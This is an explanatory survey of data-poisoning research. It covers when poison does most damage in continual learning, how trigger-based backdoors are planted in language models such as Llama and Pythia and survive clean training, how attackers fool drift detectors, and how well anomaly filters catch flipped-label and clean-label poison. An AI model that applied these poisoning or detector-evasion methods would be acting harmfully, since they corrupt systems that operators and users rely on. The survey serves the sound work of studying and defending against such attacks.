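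In Wang and Chaudhuri's tests, attacks judged only by their effect on the final classifier mostly poisoned the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and the start if it fell fast. When attacks were judged by errors along the whole stream, poisoning the start usually worked better at every learning rate, because early damage has longer to cause errors.

### Early and late backdoors in language models

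For large models, most of the evidence on timing concerns backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They put the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, put them at the end, or spread them evenly throughout.

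Spreading the poisoned examples evenly through training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, but 20 were not enough. The results for poison at the start are harder to interpret. Souly and colleagues write that 20 examples were enough there, and they suggest that clean fine-tuning somehow makes a model harder to poison afterwards. Yet in a chart caption they call poison at the start mostly ineffective. Both statements could be true if a few early examples leave a weak backdoor that adding more barely strengthens.

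Further clean training has a much clearer effect. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, no matter how many poisoned examples the model had seen first.

Those runs used a constant learning rate. When Souly and colleagues lowered it steadily during fine-tuning, poison at the end stopped working, as the one-parameter formula suggests. Poisoning the data last therefore gives an attacker an advantage only if the learning rate is still high enough. In continual learning it often is, because many operators reset the learning rate for each task.

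Souly and colleagues also tested whether a model that has seen more clean data is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. They then trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, using the same learning rate. Every copy learned the backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, after about four batches. This conflicts with their suggestion that clean fine-tuning makes a model harder to poison, though four full batches contain far more poison than 20 examples.

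Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor and also stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Poisoning early may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but less likely to be discovered by accident.

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much early poison survives later stages of training:

- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers models whose first stage of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) contained 2% poison. With a clean later stage, their scores on triggered prompts returned to the clean baseline. With 5% poison in the later stage as well, the scores moved away from it.
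- *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) deals with a planted preference for one named entity over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, 0.1% poison raised the preference by 18.6 points, and 7.4 points remained after clean instruction tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect.
- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a backdoor that survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and grew stronger with size. This held for one of two poison designs, and the other left a much weaker backdoor.

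The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the hope that clean training will remove early poison. The backdoor hardly worked right after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format in which it would later run. A test at that point would have been falsely reassuring, since the damage from this early poison appeared late.

### Poison that never stops

An attacker with a steady supply of poison doesn't have to choose a moment. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, kept a constant share $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data corrupted and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed

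$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Doubling the poison quadruples the damage if $a=2$ and doubles it if $a=1$. In the experiments, both $C$ and $a$ drifted during training, so the same share of poison can look more or less serious depending on when someone measures the damage.

According to their theory, this happens because the model is slow to learn combinations of parameters that the data determine only weakly, and a little poison can move the parameters a long way in those directions. As training continues, the model reaches more of these weak directions, and the poison's influence grows as a power of training time. For larger models, the theory predicts that $a$ starts near 1 and rises, which would make small doses relatively less harmful as training goes on. For smaller models, it predicts that $a$ falls towards 0, where the size of the dose hardly matters.

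Halder and colleagues acknowledge that applying the theory to real language models requires assumptions they haven't established. Their experiments vary the length of exposure but not the position of the poison, so they can't show whether a late dose is worse than an early one.

### How far the claim holds

A fair test would insert the same number of poisoned samples at different points in training, follow each insertion with the same amount of clean training, and score the model separately on old, poisoned and future concepts. None of these studies does all three.

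Poison does more damage to a concept after the model has learned it, almost by definition, because it can't overwrite what the model hasn't learned yet. But the damage doesn't necessarily keep growing as the model learns more tasks. In the only direct test, later poison did slightly less damage per concept. Early poison seems worse for the model's ability to learn later tasks, at least with blur, which did the most harm when applied in the first task. Backdoors usually work better when planted late, because less clean training follows to weaken them. That advantage disappears if the learning rate has fallen too far, and at least one kind of backdoor works even when planted early.

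## Why is late poison harder to notice?

An operator can notice poison by its effect on the model or by something odd in the data. Both kinds of evidence tend to be weaker when poison arrives late, but by then the operator has a trained model to check new data against.

### Nobody may be measuring the old tasks

The operator needs labelled images of 0s and 1s to see accuracy on them fall, but in continual learning those images are usually no longer available. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the operator can then monitor only current-task accuracy, which a well-targeted attack may hardly change.

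This is partly the operator's choice. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, so where privacy rules allow it, the operator could keep a hundred images from each old task. Those would reveal the worst attacks, such as the 5% flipped labels that lowered EWC's score on the first task by 30 points. They wouldn't reliably reveal 3% clean-label poison, which lowered EWC's score by 5 points, because with a hundred test images, chance alone moves a score of 63% by about that much.

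In the *PACOL* experiments, a comparison with clean runs shows that poison caused the 5-point drop. An operator has only one run, so they must decide without that comparison whether a drop comes from poison or ordinary forgetting.

Sometimes even a complete test set reveals little about poisoning. Hu and Duan split CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks, poisoned ten of them, and trained only the last layer of a large pre-trained image model. Test accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" and did not reveal which tasks were poisoned. Accuracy was less stable in a smaller network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. They attribute the difference to the large model's frozen pre-trained layers, which could already extract useful features.

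### The validation images come from the same delivery

Before deploying an updated model, an operator normally tests it on validation images, which the model hasn't trained on. In continual learning, these usually come from the new task's data. If a supplier has poisoned that data, the validation images are poisoned too.

Pawlak and colleagues measured the consequences on CIFAR-100, split into a first task of fifty classes and five later tasks of ten classes each. They corrupted the fourth task and trained the model using Learning without Forgetting. The table gives the model's percentage accuracy on clean test images from the fourth task, right after it learned that task.

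| Training images in the fourth task | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Clean | 78.9 |
| All ten classes blurred | 64.4 |
| Five of the ten classes blurred | 52.2 |
| All ten classes corrupted, in five different ways | 37.1 |

Validation accuracy and clean test accuracy were almost the same without poison, but with it, clean test accuracy fell to the values in the table while validation accuracy still looked reasonable in every case. A network that has learned to recognise a class by its blur does well on blurred validation images and badly on sharp ones. Pawlak and colleagues add that the operator can't know in advance how accurate a model should be on an unfamiliar task, so a mediocre score isn't suspicious.

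Flipped labels have a similar effect. If 3% of the labels in a delivery are wrong, so are about 3% of the validation labels. A model that did not learn the flipped labels would score at most 97%, while one that learned them could score higher. An operator who compared two versions of a model by this score might therefore choose the more damaged one.

Pawlak and colleagues assume that the operator has no independent validation data, which is often realistic. But with about 200 images from another source, the operator could easily notice a gap of 20 points between the two scores. The scores match on clean data, so a large gap is a warning even if the operator doesn't know how hard the task is. However, these images would show only the new classes, so they wouldn't reveal poison that damages only old ones.

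### Poison can make up most of an update

Most standard defences, including outlier detection, assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this may not hold when one supplier provides a whole task. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the fourth task held a tenth of all the data, so a supplier who poisoned half of it would have poisoned 5% of the whole dataset but 50% of the data in that update.

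When a defence checks one update at a time, its success depends on the share of that update that is poisoned. For example, a filter might discard images that differ from the typical image labelled 8. If 60% of the images labelled 8 in the update carry the same alteration, the typical image is a poisoned one, and the filter will discard the clean 8s.

However, attacks that depend on such large shares are fairly easy to notice. Pawlak and colleagues could set the strength of each corruption from 1 to 5. At strength 1, it did negligible harm to other tasks and resembled the small random changes that engineers often make deliberately to training images. Stronger corruption did more damage but was easier to see. Anyone who opened a few dozen files would notice that half the classes were blurred. The flipped labels in the *PACOL* experiments made up at most 5% of the data, so the usual assumption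 still holds for those attacks.

### New data is supposed to look unusual

Clean new data can look unusual, so a filter that rejected everything unusual would stop the model from learning anything new. For example, clean images of 8 look unusual to a model trained only on 0s and 1s. Operators update their models because the world has changed, and researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and labels.

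*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes genuine drift from adversarial drift, a false change that an attacker injects. It covers systems that learn from a continuous stream of samples and use a drift detector to decide when to adapt. Most detectors track the classifier's error rate or a simple statistic of the data. After a small change, the system starts storing recent samples and training a new classifier on them in the background, and this classifier replaces the old one after a larger change.

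Korycki and Krawczyk argue that these drift detectors can't recognise adversarial drift, because they measure how much the data has changed without examining its content. Ordinary late poison has to overcome whatever protects the old model. An attacker can avoid this by triggering a false drift alarm, which makes the system discard the old model and rely on one trained on recent samples, including the poison.

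An attacker can also inject false drift during a genuine change, so that the system receives contradictory evidence and adapts slowly or not at all. If people label only the samples that look most informative, unusual-looking poison wastes their time even when they recognise it.

Poison can arrive as single samples or as false concepts. Single samples might be a few 0s labelled 8, scattered over weeks of data. At low rates, outlier detection may catch some of them, and they don't usually set off a false alarm. A false concept is a group of samples that agree with each other, like a new style of handwriting in which 8s look like 0s. Korycki and Krawczyk expect it to escape methods that look for outliers or noise, because no sample is an outlier within the group. An attacker needs considerable knowledge of the real data to build one.

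### A detector trained to ignore false drift

Their own detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress recent samples and reconstruct them. For a sample with features $x_i$ and label $y$, the reconstruction error is

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde{y}_k)^2}$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the tildes mark the network's reconstructions. The error is small for samples that resemble what the network has learned. The detector averages it over batches of 25 to 100 samples and fits a trend across recent batches. If the trend up to one batch doesn't help to predict the trend at the next, the detector reports drift.

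The detector keeps learning from the stream, so poison could corrupt it too. Korycki and Krawczyk therefore limit how far extreme samples can move its parameters. They also add a noise gate, which models the noise in each input and switches off inputs that seem corrupted.

They tested the detector on twelve streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples, half of them artificial and half from real sources such as network intrusion records. In one experiment, they gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the samples. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. They compared their detector with five others, using the same kind of classifier throughout.

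They define their robustness score as the share of accuracy that poison removes, which would make a low score good, but they treat high scores as better. Their ranking fits their description of the accuracy results, so the published figures are presumably the share of accuracy that remains after poisoning. On that reading, their detector keeps an average of 82% of its accuracy over the twelve streams with wrong labels and 75% with false concepts, compared with 66% and 46% for the best-ranked rival.

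They also tested their detector with one or both protections removed. The results are averages over the twelve streams, from runs with all the labels and runs with only some.

| Version of the detector | Wrong labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Limited influence of extreme samples | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise gate | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Limiting extreme samples helped more against scattered wrong labels, and the noise gate helped more against false concepts. Without either protection, the detector was about as vulnerable as its rivals, so the choice of network alone doesn't explain its success.

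The false concepts did more damage with far less poison. A hundred of them contain 25,000 samples, at most 2.5% of any stream, yet Korycki and Krawczyk report that all five rival systems ended up worse than random guessing. Damage this severe is surprising, because in a stream of a million samples, evenly spaced false concepts would leave the system nearly 10,000 clean samples to recover on after each one. Still, the result fits the point about small updates, since 250 poisoned samples in a row can fill several whole batches even if they are a tiny part of the stream.

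It's less clear that the detector can tell when data is hostile. The false concepts were brief and the genuine ones lasted much longer, so a detector that ignored brief changes might also have done well. Korycki and Krawczyk explicitly assume that attacks are a small part of the stream, which may not hold when a supplier provides a whole task. Their false concepts also came from standard data generators, not from an attacker trying to fool this detector.

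### Later work on drift and poison

An attacker may prefer to avoid an alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that an attacker can construct data streams that change without triggering common drift detectors. These detectors therefore can't prove that a change is genuine or that no change has occurred.

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues studied classifiers that detect hostile network traffic and Android malware. They tried to separate poison from drift with CADE, a drift detector that places similar samples close together and flags those far from every known group. On the Android data, poisoned and drifting samples were scattered over the same regions, so distance couldn't separate them.

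A detector designed for poison had the opposite problem. On familiar network traffic it caught 96% of the poisoned samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly from false alarms. When Yudin and colleagues tested it on Gmail traffic, which they had left out of training to simulate drift, its error rate rose to 72%.

Some systems seek out unusual samples to train on. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes a set-up in which the operator adds the most drifted samples to the training set, because the current classifier probably handles those worst. Analysts check the labels, but clean-label poison passes that check because its labels are correct. Looking unusual therefore helps the poison get into the training set.

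Adding more poison doesn't always help the attacker. Yang and colleagues count their backdoor as successful only if the classifier accepts a malicious file with the trigger and the drift detector doesn't send the file to an analyst. For detectors that learn to compress and reconstruct their inputs, more poison sometimes lowered the success rate. In learning to represent all the poisoned samples, the detector moved files with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones. An attack that works on a classifier alone may therefore fail against a classifier and detector together.

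### When a penalty can't tell poison from change

Hu and Duan's theorem about regularisation-based methods relies on poison resembling genuine change. Hu and Duan classify attacks on a sequence of $T$ tasks by how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the attacker's changes are, and whether those changes follow a pattern.

An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence gets. The attack's size depends on $M$, a cap on the average squared change to a poisoned task's data. The attack is unbounded if $M$ grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if $M$ grows more slowly. An attack is shifted if its changes to the data have a nonzero average, and unshifted if they average to zero.

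| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Can a regularisation-based method guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or unshifted | No |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or unshifted | Yes, with a suitable defence |
| Frequent | Bounded | Unshifted | Yes |

Convergence here means that the model's excess error shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate. Hu and Duan prove the negative results for the easiest setting, in which all the clean tasks come from the same distribution, so there is no genuine drift. Because the general case includes this setting, the results also rule out a guarantee for the general case.

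The proof needs only a model that estimates a single number, $w^*$. Each task provides one noisy measurement $y_t$, to which the attacker adds $\eta_t$. A regularisation-based method then takes a weighted average of its old estimate and the new measurement:

$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t)$$

The weight $c_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and a stronger penalty brings it closer to 1. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ every time. If $m_t$ is the average error after task $t$, then

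$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-\Delta)$$

If the product of the weights shrinks to zero, the error approaches $\Delta$. Otherwise, the starting point permanently affects the model, and some of the initial error would remain even without an attack.

For example, let the true value be 5, the starting estimate 0, $\Delta=2$ and every weight one half. The average estimate goes to 3.5, then 5.25, then about 6.1, and settles at 7. It passes the true value, but the method has no way to detect from the data that it should stop there.

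In late poisoning, the model starts out correct, so $m_0=0$. With a constant weight $c$, the error after $n$ poisoned updates is $\Delta(1-c^n)$. If $c=0.9$, the error is 10% of the attacker's shift after one update and 65% after ten. Freezing the model would keep it correct, but only because this example contains nothing new to learn.

For unbounded noise, the proof relies on the fact that averaging $T$ independent measurements reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of at most $T$. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows as fast as $T$, the error never shrinks to zero. But noise that large should be easy to notice, so the result for shifted data matters more for late poison that is meant to stay hidden.

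The theorem is also limited in scope, because its proof has the attacker poison every task, which is the most extreme kind of frequent attack. The measurements then look exactly as if the true value were $w^*+\Delta$, so no method could tell the difference from those measurements alone. If the attacker had shifted only a tenth of the tasks, a defender might notice that those tasks differed from the rest, but the proof doesn't establish how well that would work.

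Real attacks are also hard to classify as frequent or infrequent. Hu and Duan call ten poisoned tasks out of 100 infrequent in their experiments, but an attacker who kept up that rate indefinitely would count as frequent.

### What the operator has gained by then

Before a later update, the operator can run the current model on every new sample, which is impossible before the first training run because there is no model yet. A real 0 labelled 1 stands out because the model classifies it as a 0 with high confidence. The same mismatch between output and label makes flipped samples have a large effect on training, so the most damaging ones should be the easiest to find this way. The check is harder to interpret for new classes, because the output of a model that has never learned 8 also differs from the correct label on a clean 8.

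Yudin and colleagues provide some evidence that an existing model can help separate poison from drift. They gradually replaced a sample's features with values from other samples and measured how far the model's output moved. In one network-traffic test, it moved by about 225% for samples with a backdoor trigger, 150% for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When they used a different application to simulate drift, its samples looked like familiar traffic on this measure, but samples with the trigger still stood out.

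This test worked because the model already had the backdoor and enough noise destroyed the trigger. It might catch an attacker who tries to use or renew a backdoor, but it helps much less against poison aimed at a model that is still clean.

A small update is also easier to inspect. If a share $\rho$ of the samples is poisoned, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ random samples is

$$1-(1-\rho)^n$$

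Suppose an attacker flips the labels of 500 images. In a collection of 50,000, they make up 1%, and a person would have to check about 300 images for a 95% chance of finding a mislabeled one. In an update of 5,000, they make up 10%, and checking 29 images is enough. This higher concentration defeats a filter built for small minorities, but it makes the poison easier for a person to find. Inspection would still miss changes that people can't see, such as the slight alterations to images in the *PACOL* attack and Umer and Polikar's faint triggers.

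## How does an anomaly filter work, and how much poison does it catch?

An anomaly filter scores each incoming sample by how unusual it is and keeps the highest-scoring ones out of training. Operators need one because a large update has too many samples to check by hand. Researchers often call this filtering data sanitisation. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes it as a common defence, but one that attackers can plan around.

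Most filters measure how unusual a sample's pixels or features are, so they can miss clean-label poison, which can look ordinary by that measure and still have a harmful gradient. The usual argument for filtering, given in eCampusOntario's 2025 textbook chapter *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, is that poisoned samples must differ from the rest of the training data to influence the model, but that difference may not be one these filters measure.

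### From sample to decision

The filter first turns the sample into a vector, a list of numbers. The simplest choice is the raw pixels, which give 784 numbers for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. An operator who has a trained model can instead run the image through it and record the activity of the layer just before the output. These numbers, called features, reflect what the model has learned to recognise. A third option is t-SNE, which places a whole dataset on a two-dimensional map so that similar samples are mostly close together.

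An anomaly filter computes a score for each new sample and compares it with a threshold. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical design. The operator checks a small amount of data by hand, splits it by class and fits one detector to each class. The threshold for a class might be the score that 99% of its checked samples stay below. The filter rejects a new sample if its score is above the threshold for its label.

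A filter with that threshold discards about 1% of clean samples and any poisoned ones that score above it. A filter with a removal budget ranks the samples in an update by score and discards a fixed share from the top. With a 5% budget, it discards 500 samples out of 10,000 even if all of them are clean. If 20% of the 10,000 are poisoned, it can remove at most a quarter of the poison.

The operator can also hold suspicious samples for a person to review, which takes about 42 minutes for 500 images at five seconds each. The reviewer would easily spot a 0 labelled 9, but would probably put clean-label poison back along with the clean images.

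Continual learning makes it harder to find data for fitting the detector. Corizzo and Faber (2025), in a tutorial on anomaly detection in continual learning, point out that data that is normal in one task can be anomalous in another. A heart rate that is normal for someone running would be alarming in someone asleep. The operator therefore can't rely on a detector fitted to earlier tasks. They have to either check some of the new task's data by hand or fit the detector to the unchecked update, including any poison in it.

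Fitting a filter to unchecked data does little harm if little of the data is poisoned. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples in a class are poisoned, and they all lie at a distance $D$ from the average of the clean ones. They pull the average of the whole class towards them by $\varepsilon D$, which leaves them $(1-\varepsilon)D$ away from it. This shift hardly matters at 1% poison but does at 30%. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) reports that with 30% poison, an attacker could subvert a filter fitted to the poisoned data and raise a classifier's error on 1s and 7s to 40%. With a filter fitted independently of that data, the error could not have exceeded 7%.

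### Four scores

The simplest score is the distance to the class centre. For a class $y$ with $n_y$ samples, it is

$$s(x)=\lVert \phi(x)-c_y\rVert,\qquad c_y=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\phi(x_i)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the vector for sample $x$, and $c_y$ is the average vector of the class. Suppose each vector has two numbers and the centre of the 8s is at (4, 1). An ordinary 8 at (5, 1) scores 1. A 0 at (1, 5) that an attacker has labelled 8 scores $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$.

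A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, designed it to find a simple region that leaves out a share of the data chosen in advance. In its most basic form, the boundary is a straight line or flat surface between the data and the origin, the point where every number is zero. The score is

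$$s(x)=\rho-w\cdot\phi(x)$$

where $w$ sets the direction of the boundary and $\rho$ its position. A positive score means that the sample lies outside the region. With $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\rho=2$, a sample at (2, 2) scores −0.8 and is inside, while one at (1, 1) scores 0.6 and is outside. A sample at (10, 10) scores −12, so this version treats it as perfectly normal however far it is from everything else. More flexible versions can bend the boundary around the data. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for a popular software library, warns that the method's training data shouldn't contain outliers. An operator who fits it to an unchecked update ignores that advice.

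An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a sample from the others. Take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A single cut at a random place between 1 and 10 separates the 10 from the rest two times out of three, but no single cut can isolate the 3. With longer vectors, the method picks a random number in the vector for each cut and continues until each sample is alone. It repeats this many times on random subsets of the data and averages the number of cuts. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), which applies the method to data from a particle accelerator, gives the score as

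$$s(x)=2^{-\bar{h}(x)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate $x$, $n$ is the size of each subset, and $H(m)\approx\ln m+0.577$. The quantity $c(n)$ is roughly the number of cuts a typical sample needs, which is about 10.2 for subsets of 256 samples. A sample that needs 4 cuts scores about 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44.

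The local outlier factor compares how densely packed the data is around a sample with how densely packed it is around the sample's neighbours. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced it for data with both tight and loose clusters, where no single distance threshold works for both. A sample just outside a tight cluster is suspicious, even if samples in a loose cluster are normally that far apart.

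To compute the factor, choose a number of neighbours $k$, and let $d_k(o)$ be the distance from sample $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $p$ to $o$ is the ordinary distance $d(p,o)$ or $d_k(o)$, whichever is larger. This evens out random differences between samples that are very close together. The local density of $p$ is one divided by its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

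$$\text{LOF}(p)=\frac{\text{average local density of the neighbours of }p}{\text{local density of }p}$$

For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 6, with $k=2$, the nearest neighbours of 6 are 3 and 2. The average reachability distance from 6 to these neighbours is 3.5, while 3 and 2 each have an average of 1.5 to their own neighbours. The factor for 6 is therefore 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3, and the factor for 2 is exactly 1. Breunig and colleagues proved that samples deep inside a fairly even cluster have a factor close to 1.

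That is a weakness when poisoned samples resemble each other, because they can form a cluster. *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) notes that detectors based on nearest neighbours fail against poisoned samples placed close together. Flipped samples may cluster even if the attacker doesn't plan it, since a hundred images of 0 in a dataset of 8s and 9s resemble one another.

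### Whether the filter uses the label

If an attacker labels an ordinary 8 from the new task as a 9, the image's vector doesn't change. A filter that uses only the input gives the image the same score under either label, so it can catch the flipped label only by chance. It can catch a 0 in a dataset of 8s and 9s because the image itself is unusual there, whatever its label.

Isolation forests, one-class SVMs and local outlier factors all work on the input alone unless the operator fits a separate one for each class, as Paudice and colleagues did. Distance to the class centre normally uses the label, because the label determines which centre to measure from. Another way to use the label is to add it to the vector. *Curie* (2016), a filter for problems with two classes, multiplies the label by a weight $\omega$ and treats the result as one more number in the vector. The squared distance between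 two samples becomes

$$\sum_i (x_i-x_i')^2+\omega^2(y-y')^2$$

With labels of 0 and 1 and $\omega=3$, a mislabelled 8 at a squared distance of 1 from the other 8s moves to a squared distance of 10.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes a filter that uses a pre-trained network's features to compare each sample with the centres of all the classes. It takes the class with the nearest centre as the sample's real label. An 8 labelled 9 should lie nearer the centre of the 8s, which exposes the false label. But if the 0s were learned earlier and their centre wasn't saved, a 0 labelled 9 passes when it is nearer the 9s than the 8s. An operator could catch more of these by saving the old classes' centres, which take up far less space than the old images.

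eCampusOntario describes a method that corrects labels instead of discarding samples. If enough of a sample's nearest neighbours share a label, the sample gets that label. This should work for an 8 labelled 9, because most nearby 8s have the right label. It could fail for old-task images, whose nearest neighbours may be other flipped images with the same wrong label.

None of these label checks works against clean-label poison.

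### What the filters caught

Liu and Ditzler tested all four scores on both flipped and clean-label samples. In one test, they used only the 0s and 1s from their rotated digits and poisoned the fifth task to attack the first. In the other, the first task was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and they poisoned the second, telling birds from cats. In both, 1% of the later task's data was poison, and the filters could remove between 1% and 5%. The features came from the model after it had learned the first task.

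The flipped samples were images from the old task, so even a filter that ignored the labels had a chance of detecting them. The table gives the percentage of flipped samples that each filter removed with a 5% budget.

| Filter | Digits, pixels | Digits, features | Digits, t-SNE | Photos, pixels | Photos, features | Photos, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | 98.5 | 96.4 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 57.6 | 9.4 |
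| One-class SVM | 67.1 | 66.0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Isolation forest | 76.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 | 11.6 | 59.4 | 10.3 |
| Local outlier factor | 19.2 | 29.8 | 33.1 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 10.1 |

The next table gives the same percentages for clean-label samples.

| Filter | Digits, pixels | Digits, features | Digits, t-SNE | Photos, pixels | Photos, features | Photos, t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
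| Distance to class centre | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| One-class SVM | 17.9 | 18.2 | 13.1 | 16.9 | 57.7 | 2.3 |
| Isolation forest | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Local outlier factor | 7.5 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Deleting the same number of samples at random would remove 5% of the poison on average, so most of the figures for clean-label samples are close to chance.

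For flipped samples, the best representation depended on the data. Raw pixels worked well for digits, because a 0 and a 1 have ink in different places. For photographs, centre distance on raw pixels caught only 10.3%. Pixel distances between photographs depend heavily on brightness and background, which are poor clues to whether the picture shows a bird or a car. Using the trained model's features raised this to 57.6%. That model had learned to recognise aeroplanes and cars, which probably helped it distinguish them from birds and cats.

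The isolation forest did best on the t-SNE map of the digits, where it caught 91.3% of flipped samples with a budget of only 1%. The local outlier factor caught 33.1% on the same kind of map with a 5% budget. A likely reason is that t-SNE gathered the old images into small, isolated clusters. A few random cuts can separate such a cluster from everything else, but a sample inside it has close neighbours, so its local outlier factor looks normal. Liu and Ditzler don't report where the poison lay on the map, so this is a guess.

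The local outlier factor did poorly in every test of flipped samples. Paudice and colleagues had also found it the weakest of five filters on digits, though one of the best on spam. They attribute the result on digits to the difficulty of estimating density from few samples with many features. They had 800 images of 784 pixels each to fit the filter.

### What a removal budget costs

The second task in the CIFAR-10 test contains 10,000 photographs, so 1% poison is 100 images, and a filter with a 5% budget removes 500. The next table applies Liu and Ditzler's percentages to an update of that size.

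| Filter and poison | Poison removed | Clean samples removed | Poison left | Share of remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 5 | 495 | 95 | 1.00% |
| Centre distance on pixels, clean-label digits | 8 | 492 | 92 | 0.97% |
| Centre distance on features, flipped photos | 58 | 442 | 42 | 0.44% |
| Centre distance on pixels, flipped digits | 98 | 402 | 2 | 0.02% |

Catching 8 poisoned samples is barely better than chance. Random deletion would catch 8 or more about one time in eight, and the operator would lose 492 clean samples for almost no benefit. Catching 98 is a success, but the operator still loses 402 clean samples.

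In general, if a share $\rho$ of the data is poison and a filter with budget $b$ catches a share $r$ of it, the poisoned share of what it discards is

$$\frac{r\rho}{b}$$

For the flipped digits, about 20% of the discarded samples are poisoned (0.985 × 0.01/0.05). If only 0.1% of the data were poisoned, even a filter that caught all the poison would, with a 5% budget, discard 49 clean samples for every poisoned one.

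Raising the budget also brings diminishing returns. For flipped digits, the first 100 samples that centre distance removes include about 59 poisoned ones, and the next four groups of 100 include 19, 11, 7 and 3. An operator who can tolerate a few poisoned samples in the data might therefore stop at a budget of 2% or 3%.

The clean samples that a filter discards are the most unusual ones, such as 8s in rare handwriting, and a model that never trains on them may do worse on similar images later. Liu and Ditzler don't report which clean samples their filters removed. Paudice and colleagues found that, without an attack, a filter based on the distance to a sample's fifth-nearest neighbour raised the overall error on digits from 3.7% to 4.4% when its threshold was at the 90th percentile, and to 3.9% at the 99th. On spam, it raised the error from 11.2% to 11.7% and 11.4% at the same thresholds.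 These increases are small, but an average over all test samples could hide a larger loss on rare ones.

### Why clean-label poison mostly gets through

Altering an image slightly doesn't move it far compared with the normal differences between images. If an attacker can change each of a digit's 784 pixels by at most a tenth of the brightness range, the change has a length of at most $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$. Suppose the original image is at a distance of 6 from its class centre, and the change is at right angles to the line between them. The new distance is $\sqrt{6^2+2.8^2}$, or about 6.6, which may be within the ordinary range for the class.

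But the one-class SVM caught 57.7% of the clean-label poison samples in the features of photographs, a result that Liu and Ditzler call surprising and don't explain. The large budget can't be the only reason, because the filter already caught 33.7% with a budget of 1%, when about a third of the 100 samples it removed were poison.

The poison may have been unusual in a way that only this score could detect. If the altered images produced weak features, they would lie closer to the origin than other images without being far from the class centre. In the earlier example, a sample at (1, 1) was outside the one-class boundary but only 1.4 from a centre at (2, 2). This explanation would fit the results for centre distance and the isolation forest, which caught 4.5% and 2.6% of the poison on the same features.

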